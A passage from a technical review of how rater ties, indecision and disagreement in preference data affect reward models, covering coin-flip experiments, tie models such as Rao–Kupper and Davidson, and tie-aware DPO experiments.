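|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

None of the four models flipped a coin before training. After training they often did, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

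The trained models matched a human coin flip less than 40% of the time, which is at best moderately better than chance. Before training, the models never flipped, and their accuracy was about a fifth to a quarter lower with the coin option than without it. This suggests that people flipped in very roughly 20–30% of cases. A model that flipped at random at the same rate would match a human flip 20–30% of the time.

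The second figure is less bad than it sounds, because the prompt describes the patients but not the person whose answer the model has to predict. Suppose that 30% of people would flip a coin between two patients, 50% would choose the first and 20% the second. The best single guess is the first patient, so a model that knew these percentages exactly would miss every coin flip. Training a model to predict individual answers is therefore a poor way to teach it how often people are undecided. The probability it assigns to a coin flip would be a better test.

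Answers also vary a lot from person to person. Dickerson and colleagues trained a separate small network for each person on 20 of that person's answers. When people had the coin option, these networks predicted the other 20 answers correctly 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the network trained on everyone together. The comparison is rough because the two tests divided the data differently.

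Language models made much less use of the same information. When the prompt included 20 of a person's decisions, GPT-4o's accuracy with the coin option fell from 47.5% to 44.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model in the study, improved the most, from 47.2% to 54.3%.

### Newer models and ordinary responses

None of these experiments includes a model released in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave many ties on the soft-gap pairs in TraceJudgeBench. That task is very different, but the result is a reason not to assume that newer models would refuse to flip a coin as the older ones did.

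The human flip rate doesn't carry over to comparisons of ordinary responses either. A coin gives both patients an equal chance of survival and spares the respondent from deciding who dies. McElfresh and colleagues cite research in which people facing moral choices "do not want to play god". A rater comparing two lentil soup recipes has no such reason to leave the choice to chance. It is probably a coincidence that people flipped in 30% of kidney decisions, close to the share of draws on Chatbot Arena.

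The kidney votes raise the possibility that raters decline to choose between responses even when nearly all of them lean the same way. A developer could test this by showing the same pairs of responses to two groups of raters and giving only one group a tie button. If the group without the button split as unevenly as 54 to 6 on pairs that the other group often tied, training the reward model to score the two responses in those pairs equally would erase a preference that most raters share.

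## Pairs on which raters disagree or contradict themselves

With one label per pair, a developer can't tell whether a second rater would have agreed, or whether the first rater would have given the same answer the next day. Checking this requires data in which several people judged the same pair, or one person judged the same response more than once.

### How often raters pick opposite winners

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets built mostly from real user requests. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs and could declare a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored the responses in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and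 a larger one as significant. They also restored the pairs with high disagreement that HelpSteer2's original release had left out.

Diverging pairs are those where raters picked opposite winners and at least one rater had a significant preference. They made up 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Raters on both sides had significant preferences in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

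A single dissenting vote could be a slip. If every rater independently picked the better response 85% of the time, four raters would be unanimous on about half of the pairs. To find out whether the disagreements had causes other than slips, Zhang and colleagues read samples of the pairs on which raters disagreed and noted what might have divided them. They could list more than one cause for a pair.

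| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Two people could easily have firm but opposite preferences between them.

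The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than rater error. The table makes this plausible, but they inferred the causes from the responses. A rater who preferred the short answer may always like short answers, or may have been in a hurry that day.

### Reward gaps and AI verdicts on divided pairs

Developers often reduce several labels to a majority vote before training, so a three-to-one vote counts the same as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 scores combined this way, and also had an AI judge compare pairs from both datasets.

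| Human verdicts | Average reward gap, HelpSteer2 | AI judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 | AI judge names a winner, MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a winner | 1.57 | 64.6% | 73.1% |
| Most raters declare a tie | 0.86 | 51.9% | 42.6% |
| Diverging | 1.22 | 57.3% | 73.8% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 | 65.0% | 76.0% |

They describe the gaps on diverging pairs as similar to those on agreed pairs. This overstates the similarity a little, since 1.22 is about halfway between the gap for ties and the gap for agreed winners. Still, the size of the gap did not help identify the most divided pairs. Given one pair with significant preferences on both sides and one other pair, guessing that the pair with the smaller gap was the divided one would have been right 44–49% of the time, depending on the dataset and reward model.

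The AI judge declared more ties on pairs where people did, but it did not respond the same way to pairs where people disagreed with each other. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would declare a tie when people's preferences diverge. This is debatable, because most people in a sharply divided group think one of the responses is better, and a judge that picks a winner is doing what they do.

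Diverging pairs become a problem when the judge consistently favours one kind of response. When one response in a diverging pair complied with a risky request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, includes 21 prompts on which models differed over whether to comply, and the complying response won every time. Responses that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous prompt lost in five of six cases. If a developer decides that a model should refuse or ask for clarification in such cases, the model's score will fall, even if many users would support the decision.

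### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that developers should check whether people's answers express preferences at all before combining them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on questions they had never thought about, then gave different opinions when asked again.

They looked for the same behaviour in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model and to the same prompt. They sorted these cases into four categories.

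| Category | What the rater was doing | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without any preference | A greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Forming a judgement on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the response or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
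| Genuine but unsettled preference | Expressing a real view that was not yet firm | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

In the greeting example, the user wrote "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The researchers couldn't think of any preference that would explain scores of 10, 50 and 100 for this reply.

Suppose the rater had instead compared the greeting with another that they always scored at 60. Going by their scores, the first greeting would have lost twice and won once. None of these judgements would have been a tie, even though the rater seems to have had no stable preference.

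Ghafouri and colleagues warn that their categories are interpretations. They didn't know what the raters were thinking, and a complete lack of preference can produce the same scores as a very unstable one. They also relied on the type of content, classing all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They did this largely because they thought nobody could have a real preference about such replies, but careless clicks would produce the same scores. Since they selected only inconsistent scores, their counts don't show how common each category is among ratings in general.

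They also report that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. This probably overstates the instability, because they matched pairs by prompt, and a rater can consistently give different scores to different responses. While narrowing their candidates down to the 44 cases, they found 135 pairs with identical prompts, of which only 65 also had identical responses.

A second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. Three pairs of requests seemed to the researchers to differ only in wording, but in 16.7% of cases a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to one about changing boron levels while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

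But the average harm ratings for the two reactor requests were 80 and 65, so some raters may have seen a real difference between them. For a pair of harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, the averages were equal and only 5% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

### Removing inconsistent raters

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves average harm ratings by 13.2 points, but their detailed results support smaller effects.

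The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. If both halves gave about the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half as much, or 6.6 points.

To find the majority verdict, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and checked whether most of them gave a harm rating above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure matches the sum of these two counts if there were about 150 prompts, in which case removing the inconsistent raters alone changed about 11% of verdicts.

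It is also unclear whether the filter removes unstable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues did not measure whether people gave the same answer twice. They grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance for random sets of that rater's scores}}.$$

The researchers interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But a rater who judges every prompt by its severity, whatever its theme, could also have a ratio near 1. A rater who gives all self-harm prompts the same score, including requests for help with prevention, would look perfectly consistent on that theme. So the finding that "inconsistent" raters are more permissive may partly reflect a different way of judging harm. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

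Repeating questions would give better evidence and need not cost much. In the researchers' example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

### Torn between two values

A rater can also be undecided because they hold several values that favour different responses. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model this by keeping the evidence for each option separate. Each value adds weight to the option it favours. If $s_1$ is the total weight for the first option and $s_2$ the total for the second, then

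$$T = s_1 + s_2, \qquad D = s_1 - s_2.$$

$T$ measures how much is at stake for the person, and $D$ measures how much the balance favours the first option. The person is indifferent if $T$ is below a threshold $a$. They are torn if $T$ is at least $a$ but $|D|$ is less than $bT$, where $b$ is a second threshold. Otherwise they have a clear preference.

Suppose a person compares two pairs of lentil soup recipes, with both thresholds at 0.25. The recipes in the first pair are almost the same, with $s_1 = 0.02$ and $s_2 = 0$. The second pair has a quick soup with $s_1 = 0.40$ in its favour and a tastier one with $s_2 = 0.38$. $D$ is 0.02 for both pairs, but $T$ is 0.02 for the first and 0.78 for the second, so the person is indifferent between the similar recipes and torn between the quick soup and the tastier one.

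The Bradley–Terry model uses only $D$, so it predicts the same near-even choice for both pairs. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry is the special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and every value can be used to judge each decision separately. Their term "indifference" covers differences too small to matter as well as exact equality, while being torn is close to incomparability.

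They then simulated what happens when torn or indifferent people have to choose. Each simulated person compared candidates for a benefit on five features, and a learner that assumed the Bradley–Terry model estimated how much each feature mattered to that person. The table shows the value lost when the learned rule picked one of five candidates, as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst choices.

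| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| By flipping a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By the most important feature that clearly separated the two | 1.1% | 17% |
| By picking the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forced answers did little harm on average, even though the estimated weights were off by 14–24% of the largest possible error. The coin flips shifted the weights in no particular direction, while the preference for similar candidates shifted them towards the person's own characteristics.

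Letting people say they were undecided made the learned weights much more accurate. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale where the maximum is 2. It was 0.16 when people had to choose and their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When the learner discarded the undecided answers, as Meta did with pairs of similar responses for Llama 3, the error was 0.34. Separate buttons for "torn" and "indifferent" were hardly better than a single "undecided" button. The learner could probably tell the two apart from the candidates' features, which it had in advance, but a reward model has no such list of features.

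These simulated people also reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise, and the learner chose the most informative questions. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press "undecided" to save effort.

Their evidence from real people comes from Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviews about kidney allocation, each covering three choices between patients. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight did so on two or more choices. One said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". But the signs included hedges as mild as "probably", and people naturally go back and forth when explaining a decision aloud. The interviews support the assumption that people are often undecided, but they don't test the thresholds or the gains from reporting indecision.

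### Preferences that no single comparison can reveal

Some values concern a set of decisions as a whole. In an example from Flanigan and Si, a rule must give each of two goods to either Ann or Ben (names added). Someone who cares about equality wants each person to get one.

When asked who should get the first good, this person would choose Ann if the second goes to Ben, and Ben if the second goes to Ann. The question doesn't specify who gets the second good, so the two considerations cancel. The same happens when the question is about the second good. Flanigan and Si prove that when a value cancels like this on every question, no number of pairwise answers can show how much it matters, provided the person treats the possible patterns of other decisions symmetrically.

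Suppose this person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and favouring family a weight of 0.1. If Ann is a relative, every answer will slightly favour Ann, and the learner will conclude that Ann should get both goods. By the person's own values, that outcome is worth only 0.10, whereas one good each is worth 0.95.

A learner can use pairwise answers to recover the relative weights of values that apply to each decision separately. The answers can also reflect some values that concern the whole set of decisions, but a learner that ignores those values may misread the answers. For example, someone who wants Ann to receive slightly more than half of the goods overall may favour her in every individual answer, and the learner then gives her everything.

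Similarly, a chatbot user who wants varied restaurant recommendations may rate any two good restaurants as tied, yet object strongly if the chatbot always recommends the same one.

### When more than one answer is reasonable

Raters may also be unsure what the question means. A comment can be toxic under one reasonable reading of the instructions and harmless under another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared forced choice with a format in which raters mark every answer that could reasonably apply.

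The choice of format changed which AI judge looked best. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most closely with people's forced choices, and Mistral Small came seventh out of eight. When the researchers compared the full sets of reasonable answers instead, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. This seems to be an extreme case, since 30% is the largest loss they report across 11 rating tasks.

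Such reversals occur because people and AI judges settle unclear cases differently. Suppose people think a comment could reasonably be called toxic or not toxic, and answer "not toxic" when they have to choose. One AI judge also accepts both answers but picks "toxic" when forced to choose. A second accepts only "not toxic". The second judge scores higher on forced choice because its answer matches people's, although the first matches them on which answers are reasonable. A moderator who wants to remove anything that could reasonably count as toxic would be better off with the first judge.

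Collecting more forced answers doesn't show which sets of answers raters consider reasonable. If half of the raters answer "toxic", each rater may accept only the answer they gave, or all of them may accept both answers and pick at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers reveal these sets only if every possible set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, they suggest adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

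A tie button does not do the same for comparisons of two responses. With the options "left", "right" and "tie", there are seven possible sets of reasonable answers. A rater who thinks either response could be called better, depending on what "helpful" means, has no button for that view. They may press "tie", but so may a rater who thinks the responses are equally helpful whatever the word means.

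### A split vote and a unanimous tie

Suppose 100 raters compare the quick soup with the slow one. A vote for the quick soup counts as 1, a vote for the slow one as 0, and a tie as one half.

| Raters | Average label | Chance that two raters agree | Chance that one rater repeats their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 firmly prefer each soup | 0.5 | About 50% | 100% |
| All 100 consistently declare a tie | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
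| All 100 must choose, and pick at random | About 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

Bradley–Terry training therefore sets the reward gap at zero for the firm split and the unanimous tie alike.

That gap is correct if a chatbot has to recommend the same soup to everyone. Suppose a user who gets the wrong soup loses one point of satisfaction. In the divided group, users lose half a point on average whether the chatbot always recommends the quick soup or the slow one. But if it first asks whether the user is in a hurry, and can tell from the answer which soup they want, nobody gets the wrong soup. The question is worth asking if it annoys users by less than half a point. In the group that declared ties, asking gains nothing, because everyone is equally happy with either soup.

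When raters split, a developer should find out what divides them and let the model ask a clarifying question, adapt to the user or offer both answers. When raters all call a tie, it is enough to keep the two rewards equal. If raters are picking at random, the developer should offer a tie button or give their labels less weight, since a separate reward model for each person would only fit noise.

The developer first has to know which case applies. Asking several raters about a pair shows whether they are split or all consider it a tie, but the developer has to ask the same raters more than once to tell firm preferences from random picks.

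Reward models can help somewhat when a pair has only one label. Zhang and colleagues trained versions that predict an average reward for each response and a spread around it, so the difference between two rewards also has a spread. They treat a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, and one of at least 1.5 as a significant preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.2, the model predicts that 99% of raters will call the pair a tie. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that only 20% will call it a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split equally between the two responses.

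On MultiPref, this method ranked a sharply divided pair above another pair 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary reward gap. It predicted which response raters preferred as accurately as the reward gap did. Its ranking of divided pairs is good enough to help choose which pairs to send to more raters, but not to replace those raters.

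## Training reward models on data that contain ties

A developer whose raters could declare ties must decide how to handle them before training a reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner, so the simplest options are to drop the tied pairs or to *split* each tie, counting it as half a win for each response. The developer can also replace Bradley–Terry with a model that allows ties as an outcome. These treatments can produce quite different reward gaps from the same votes, and the right gap depends on why the raters declared ties.

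### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Rao and Kupper's 1967 model starts from the difference a rater perceives. Suppose the true reward gap is $d$, and the rater perceives $d$ plus a random error. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, the perceived difference is above zero with probability $\sigma(d)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Rao and Kupper added a tie threshold $a$. The rater picks the first response only if the perceived difference is above $a$, picks the second only if it is below $-a$, and otherwise declares a tie:

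$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d-a), \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \sigma(-d-a), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(d-a) - \sigma(-d-a).$$

The size of the rater's errors sets the unit for both $d$ and $a$, so doubling the errors would halve both numbers even if the responses stayed the same.

Davidson's 1970 model starts from a rule about choice, the psychologist Duncan Luce's choice axiom. Under this axiom, the odds between two options depend only on the weights of those two options, which here are $e^{r_1}$ and $e^{r_2}$. Adding a tie button must therefore leave the ratio of wins to losses at $e^d$. As Chen and colleagues explain, Davidson also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two preference probabilities. That gives a tie the weight $\nu\sqrt{e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}$, where $\nu$ is the general tendency to tie. Dividing all three weights by $\sqrt{e^{r_1}e^{r_2}}$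 gives

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{\nu + e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2}}.$$

In both models, ties are most common between equal responses and become rare as the gap grows.

### Dropping ties and splitting them

Suppose that raters call two equally good responses a tie one time in three, which requires $a = \log 2$ (about 0.69) in the Rao–Kupper model and $\nu = 1$ in Davidson's. For a pair with a true gap of 1, the last two columns show the gap that Bradley–Terry training would produce with unlimited votes.

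| Source of the votes | Win | Loss | Tie | Gap, ties dropped | Gap, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 57.6% | 15.5% | 26.9% | 1.31 | 0.90 |
| Davidson | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Dropping ties gives the correct reward gap if raters follow Davidson's model, but overstates it by 31% if they follow Rao and Kupper's. Counting each tie as half a win for each response understates the gap under both models, though by much less under Rao and Kupper's.

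This depends on which votes the tie button replaces. If there were no tie button and raters followed even a slight lean, the better response would win 73.1% of the votes and lose 26.9%. In the Rao–Kupper model, the threshold turns 15.5 percentage points of wins and 11.4 points of losses into ties. That is 21% of the wins but 42% of the losses, because the worse response usually wins by only a small margin. Dropping ties is correct if they replaced the same share of wins and losses, and splitting them is correct if they replaced the same number. The Rao–Kupper model falls between these two cases. In Davidson's model, ties replace 31% of the wins and 31% of the losses.

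For small gaps, the distortion depends only on $t$, the tie rate for equally good responses. Each entry is the factor by which training multiplies the true gap.

| Source of the votes | Ties dropped | Ties split |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | $1+t$ | $1-t^2$ |
| Davidson | $1$ | $1-t$ |

If $t$ is the same everywhere, the distortion is nearly harmless. It rescales the rewards without changing which response scores higher, and in RLHF it has roughly the same effect as changing the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The distortion does more harm when $t$ varies between topics. Suppose raters have a tie threshold, and call equally good recipes a tie 10% of the time but equally good pieces of legal advice a tie 50% of the time. Dropping ties then multiplies small reward gaps by 1.1 for recipes and 1.5 for legal advice, so RLHF gives legal advice too much weight. Splitting ties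 multiplies them by 0.99 and 0.75, so RLHF gives legal advice too little weight.

Dropping ties that come from a threshold also leaves votes that no set of scores fits exactly. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the remaining votes make neighbouring responses appear 1.31 apart. The best and worst should then be 2.62 apart, but the votes between those two imply a gap of 2.52. Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit, and Pukdee and colleagues show that this fit weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. Dropping ties therefore also reduces the influence of the pairs that raters find hardest to separate.

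The kidney experiment allows a rough check against real choices, because one group could flip a coin and another had to name a patient. The table shows the gaps between the two patients on four of the questions, calculated from the votes. The Davidson gap equals the gap with coin flips dropped.

| Question | Coin flips | Forced choice | Rao–Kupper | Davidson | Flips split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
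| 10 | 35 of 62 | 2.20 | 0.92 | 1.48 | 0.56 |
| 13 | 29 of 62 | 2.40 | 1.27 | 1.98 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 9 of 62 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| 11 | 9 of 62 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 1.01 |

When few people chose to flip a coin, every method came fairly close to the results from people who had to choose a patient. When many did, every method underestimated the gap between the two patients, and dropping the coin flips came closest. On question 10, the coin option replaced about 60% of the votes for the more popular patient but only about 20% of the votes for the other, the opposite of what a threshold model predicts. The individual gaps are imprecise because each group had only about 60 people and these questions are extreme cases. Still, the results suggest that ties can follow a pattern that neither classical model allows for.

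### What a tie rate can identify

Suppose a dataset has one label per pair, and the two responses appear in random order. Raters declared a tie in a third of the pairs, chose the left response in a third and chose the right response in a third. The Rao–Kupper model can produce these totals if the two responses in every pair have equal rewards and the tie threshold is 0.69. It can also produce them if the rewards in every pair differ by 2 and the threshold is 1.44. The better response then wins 64% of the time and loses 3%, but because it appears equally often on the left and on the right, raters still choose each side in a third of the pairs.

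So a high tie rate does not show that the rewards are close together. It does set a lower limit on the threshold. Since ties are most common between equal responses, an overall tie rate of $t$ requires

$$a \ge \log\frac{1+t}{1-t}.$$

A tie rate of one third therefore needs a threshold of at least 0.69. The threshold has no upper limit, because wider gaps can offset any increase in it.

Having a second rater judge each pair would show which explanation is right. When two raters both name a winner, they agree half the time if all the pairs are equal, and 91% of the time if every gap is 2. A reward model's accuracy on new pairs also helps distinguish the explanations. If all the pairs are equal, no model can predict the winners better than chance, whereas with gaps of 2 a perfect model would be right 95% of the time. Low accuracy is weaker evidence than high accuracy, because the model may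 have failed to learn what raters value.

With many votes on the same pair, a developer can calculate both numbers directly:

$$d = \tfrac12\left[\log\frac{w}{1-w} - \log\frac{l}{1-l}\right], \qquad a = -\tfrac12\left[\log\frac{w}{1-w} + \log\frac{l}{1-l}\right],$$

where $w$ and $l$ are the shares of wins and losses. For the Rao–Kupper votes in the example, this returns 1 and 0.69. But the calculation assumes that the Rao–Kupper model is true. Davidson's model fits the same three percentages perfectly with a gap of 1.31.

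Choosing between the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models takes a lot of data. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) reanalysed a 1950s experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-point scale, from a strong preference for one ribbon, through "no preference", to a strong preference for the other. They chose "no preference" in 43 of 300 comparisons (14%). Agresti fitted one model that reduces to Rao–Kupper when there are only three possible answers, and another that reduces to Davidson. Both fitted well, with almost identical scores on a standard measure of misfit (49.8 and 48.2, where about 53 would be expected by chance).

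The graded scale makes each answer more informative. In the second of these fits, a mild preference between the best and worst ribbons was 3.4 times as likely to favour the best as the worst, and a strong preference was 39 times as likely. But grades cannot replace repeated judgements, because each extra grade adds an unknown threshold. In the Rao–Kupper version, the secretaries needed to perceive a difference of 0.37 to express any preference, 0.83 for a moderate one and 2.40 for a strong one. Agresti could estimate these thresholds because all 30 secretaries had judged every pair. *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response* (1986) had already derived a model for graded preferences from assumptions about raters' utilities, with ties as a special case.

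Even perfect estimates of $d$ and $a$ would not show whether a tie came from incomparability, because both models place all responses on one scale. The small improvement test can help detect incomparability. Suppose two soup recipes appear equal, with a threshold of 0.69 and a tie rate of 33%. The developer improves one until it beats its original version 79% of the time and ties with it 15% of the time, which implies a gap of 2. If the Rao–Kupper model is right, the improved recipe should also tie with the other recipe 15% of the time. If that tie rate stays near 33%, the ties probably do not come from a small difference on a single scale.

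### Putting a tie into the loss

To train on ties directly, a developer uses $-\log P(\text{tie})$ as the loss for each tied pair. In the Rao–Kupper model, this is

$$-\log\sigma(d-a) \;-\; \log\sigma(-d-a) \;-\; \log(e^{2a}-1).$$

With a fixed threshold, the last term is constant. The other two terms are the losses for a win by each response, so a tied pair acts like one full win for each side. The sum of these two losses is smallest when the gap is zero. The next table shows how strongly each kind of loss pulls a tied pair back towards equality, using the thresholds from the worked example.

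| Current gap | Rao–Kupper | Davidson | Split label in Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

Dropping ties from the training data means that nothing in training pushes the scores of tied responses closer together. The reward model can then give them very different scores if they differ in a feature it has learned to reward, such as length. Training on ties can counteract the model's reliance on such spurious features.

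Forcing a winner on each tied pair is worse than dropping the pair. The Bradley–Terry loss produces larger updates on pairs with similar scores than on pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as a way of concentrating on hard examples. The updates are largest when the label contradicts the model's ranking. An arbitrary label on a tied pair can therefore influence training more than a correct label on a clear pair.

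The Rao–Kupper loss also changes how the model learns from decisive judgements. For a win, the loss is $-\log\sigma(d-a)$, which is the Bradley–Terry loss with a required margin of $a$. At a gap of zero, its gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.67 instead of 0.50. A Rao–Kupper loss can therefore outperform Bradley–Terry even on data without ties, so experiments on ties need to separate the effect of the margin from the effect of learning from ties.

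Researchers usually choose the threshold by hand, and their choice changes the reward gaps the model learns. If the true threshold is 0.69, as in the worked example, and the true gap is 1, a model trained with a threshold of 0.5 learns a gap of 0.90, and one trained with a threshold of 1.61 learns a gap of 1.67. Published experiments have used both 0.5 and 1.61.

### Experiments with DPO

Three groups tested tie-aware losses on language models in 2024, all using DPO, where the reward gap between two responses depends on how far the language model has moved from the reference model. The two models are identical at the start of training, so every gap is zero and the loss on ties is already at its minimum. Training on ties alone therefore wouldn't change the model. Ties can only limit the reward gaps that appear between tied responses when the model is also trained on decisive pairs.

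Chen and colleagues built versions of DPO from both classical models and tested them on translation and summarisation. They set the thresholds so that equally good responses would tie half the time. For translation, a language model produced 32 versions of each sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and 800 for French to English. For summarisation, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as a tie, which made about 15% of the pairs ties.

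Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response treated as the winner, lowered performance on all three tasks. With the tied pairs included, the tie-aware versions did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model.

Chen and colleagues then checked the reward gaps on new translation pairs, half clear and half tied. The table shows results for the weakest penalty they tested. The last column gives the standard deviation of the gaps on tied pairs, where the average was close to zero for every method.

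| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Spread of gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, ties labelled as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, with ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

When ties were dropped from the training data, the model usually gave one translation in a tied pair a nearly 100% chance of being better. Its reward gaps were spread as widely on tied pairs (13.2) as on pairs with a clear preference (12.0). With the Rao–Kupper loss, the spread on tied pairs was less than a third of the spread on clear pairs.

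A month later, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, examined what happens when raters have no tie button. They assumed that raters follow the Rao–Kupper model and pick at random whenever they would have declared a tie. The labels then look as if someone had split the ties, and Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that Bradley–Terry training underestimates every nonzero gap. The error is never larger than

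$$\log\frac{1+e^{2a}}{2e^{a}},$$

which is 0.22 for a threshold of 0.69 and 0.96 for a threshold of 1.61.

The result depends on raters picking at random. If they instead follow their slight preference, forced choices recover the gap exactly. The forced votes in the kidney experiment were too lopsided to fit random picking. Random picks seem more plausible for some of the pairs Liu, Ge and Zhu show from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. In one pair, the user wanted help with an outdoor running routine. One response asked what kind of running interested them, and the other asked what kind of program they wanted. Across ten reward models from an earlier study, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 0.003.

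To test the theorem, Liu, Ge and Zhu invented a reward function, generated votes from the Rao–Kupper model and trained a reward model with each loss. The tie-aware loss recovered the true gaps more accurately, by 0.02 to 0.04. This confirms the mathematics, but it is not evidence about real raters, because the votes came from the same model that the loss assumes.

They also proposed a correction for datasets without ties. On Anthropic's data, it raised a very small model's accuracy from 53% to 60% at best. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, and underestimating a gap never changes that, so removing the underestimate cannot by itself explain the gain. As they describe it, the correction also seems to shrink the gap when it should widen it. In the worked example, it would turn the learned gap of 0.90 into 0.80 instead of 1. A side effect on training, such as faster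 learning, more likely explains the improvement.

The researchers' last experiment needed ties on real text. They had no human ties, so they used two AI judges, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, to rate whether the two responses in each pair were equally good. Llama rated 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties (0.5%) and Qwen rated 3,553 as ties (2%), which fits the low tie rates of AI judges in other studies. Ties this rare would have had little effect, so the researchers trained on smaller sets with a higher share of them. The more ties a set contained, the more often the tie-aware model beat ordinary DPO, and its lead was clearest when every pair was a tie.

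We can learn little about the value of ties from that last result, because training a tie-aware DPO model only on ties does not push it away from its starting point. The comparison was effectively between an untrained model and one trained on forced labels for tied pairs. The untrained model did better, which is good evidence that such labels do harm, in line with what Chen and colleagues found for ordinary DPO.

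### *TODO* and the choice of threshold

*TODO* is the only one of the three papers that trained on ties declared by people. It uses a Rao–Kupper loss with a default threshold of 0.5, at which equally good responses tie 24% of the time. The main experiments used sets of 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, counting pairs with equal GPT-4 scores as ties. Ties made up 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of each set, replacing decisive pairs so that the set size stayed the same.

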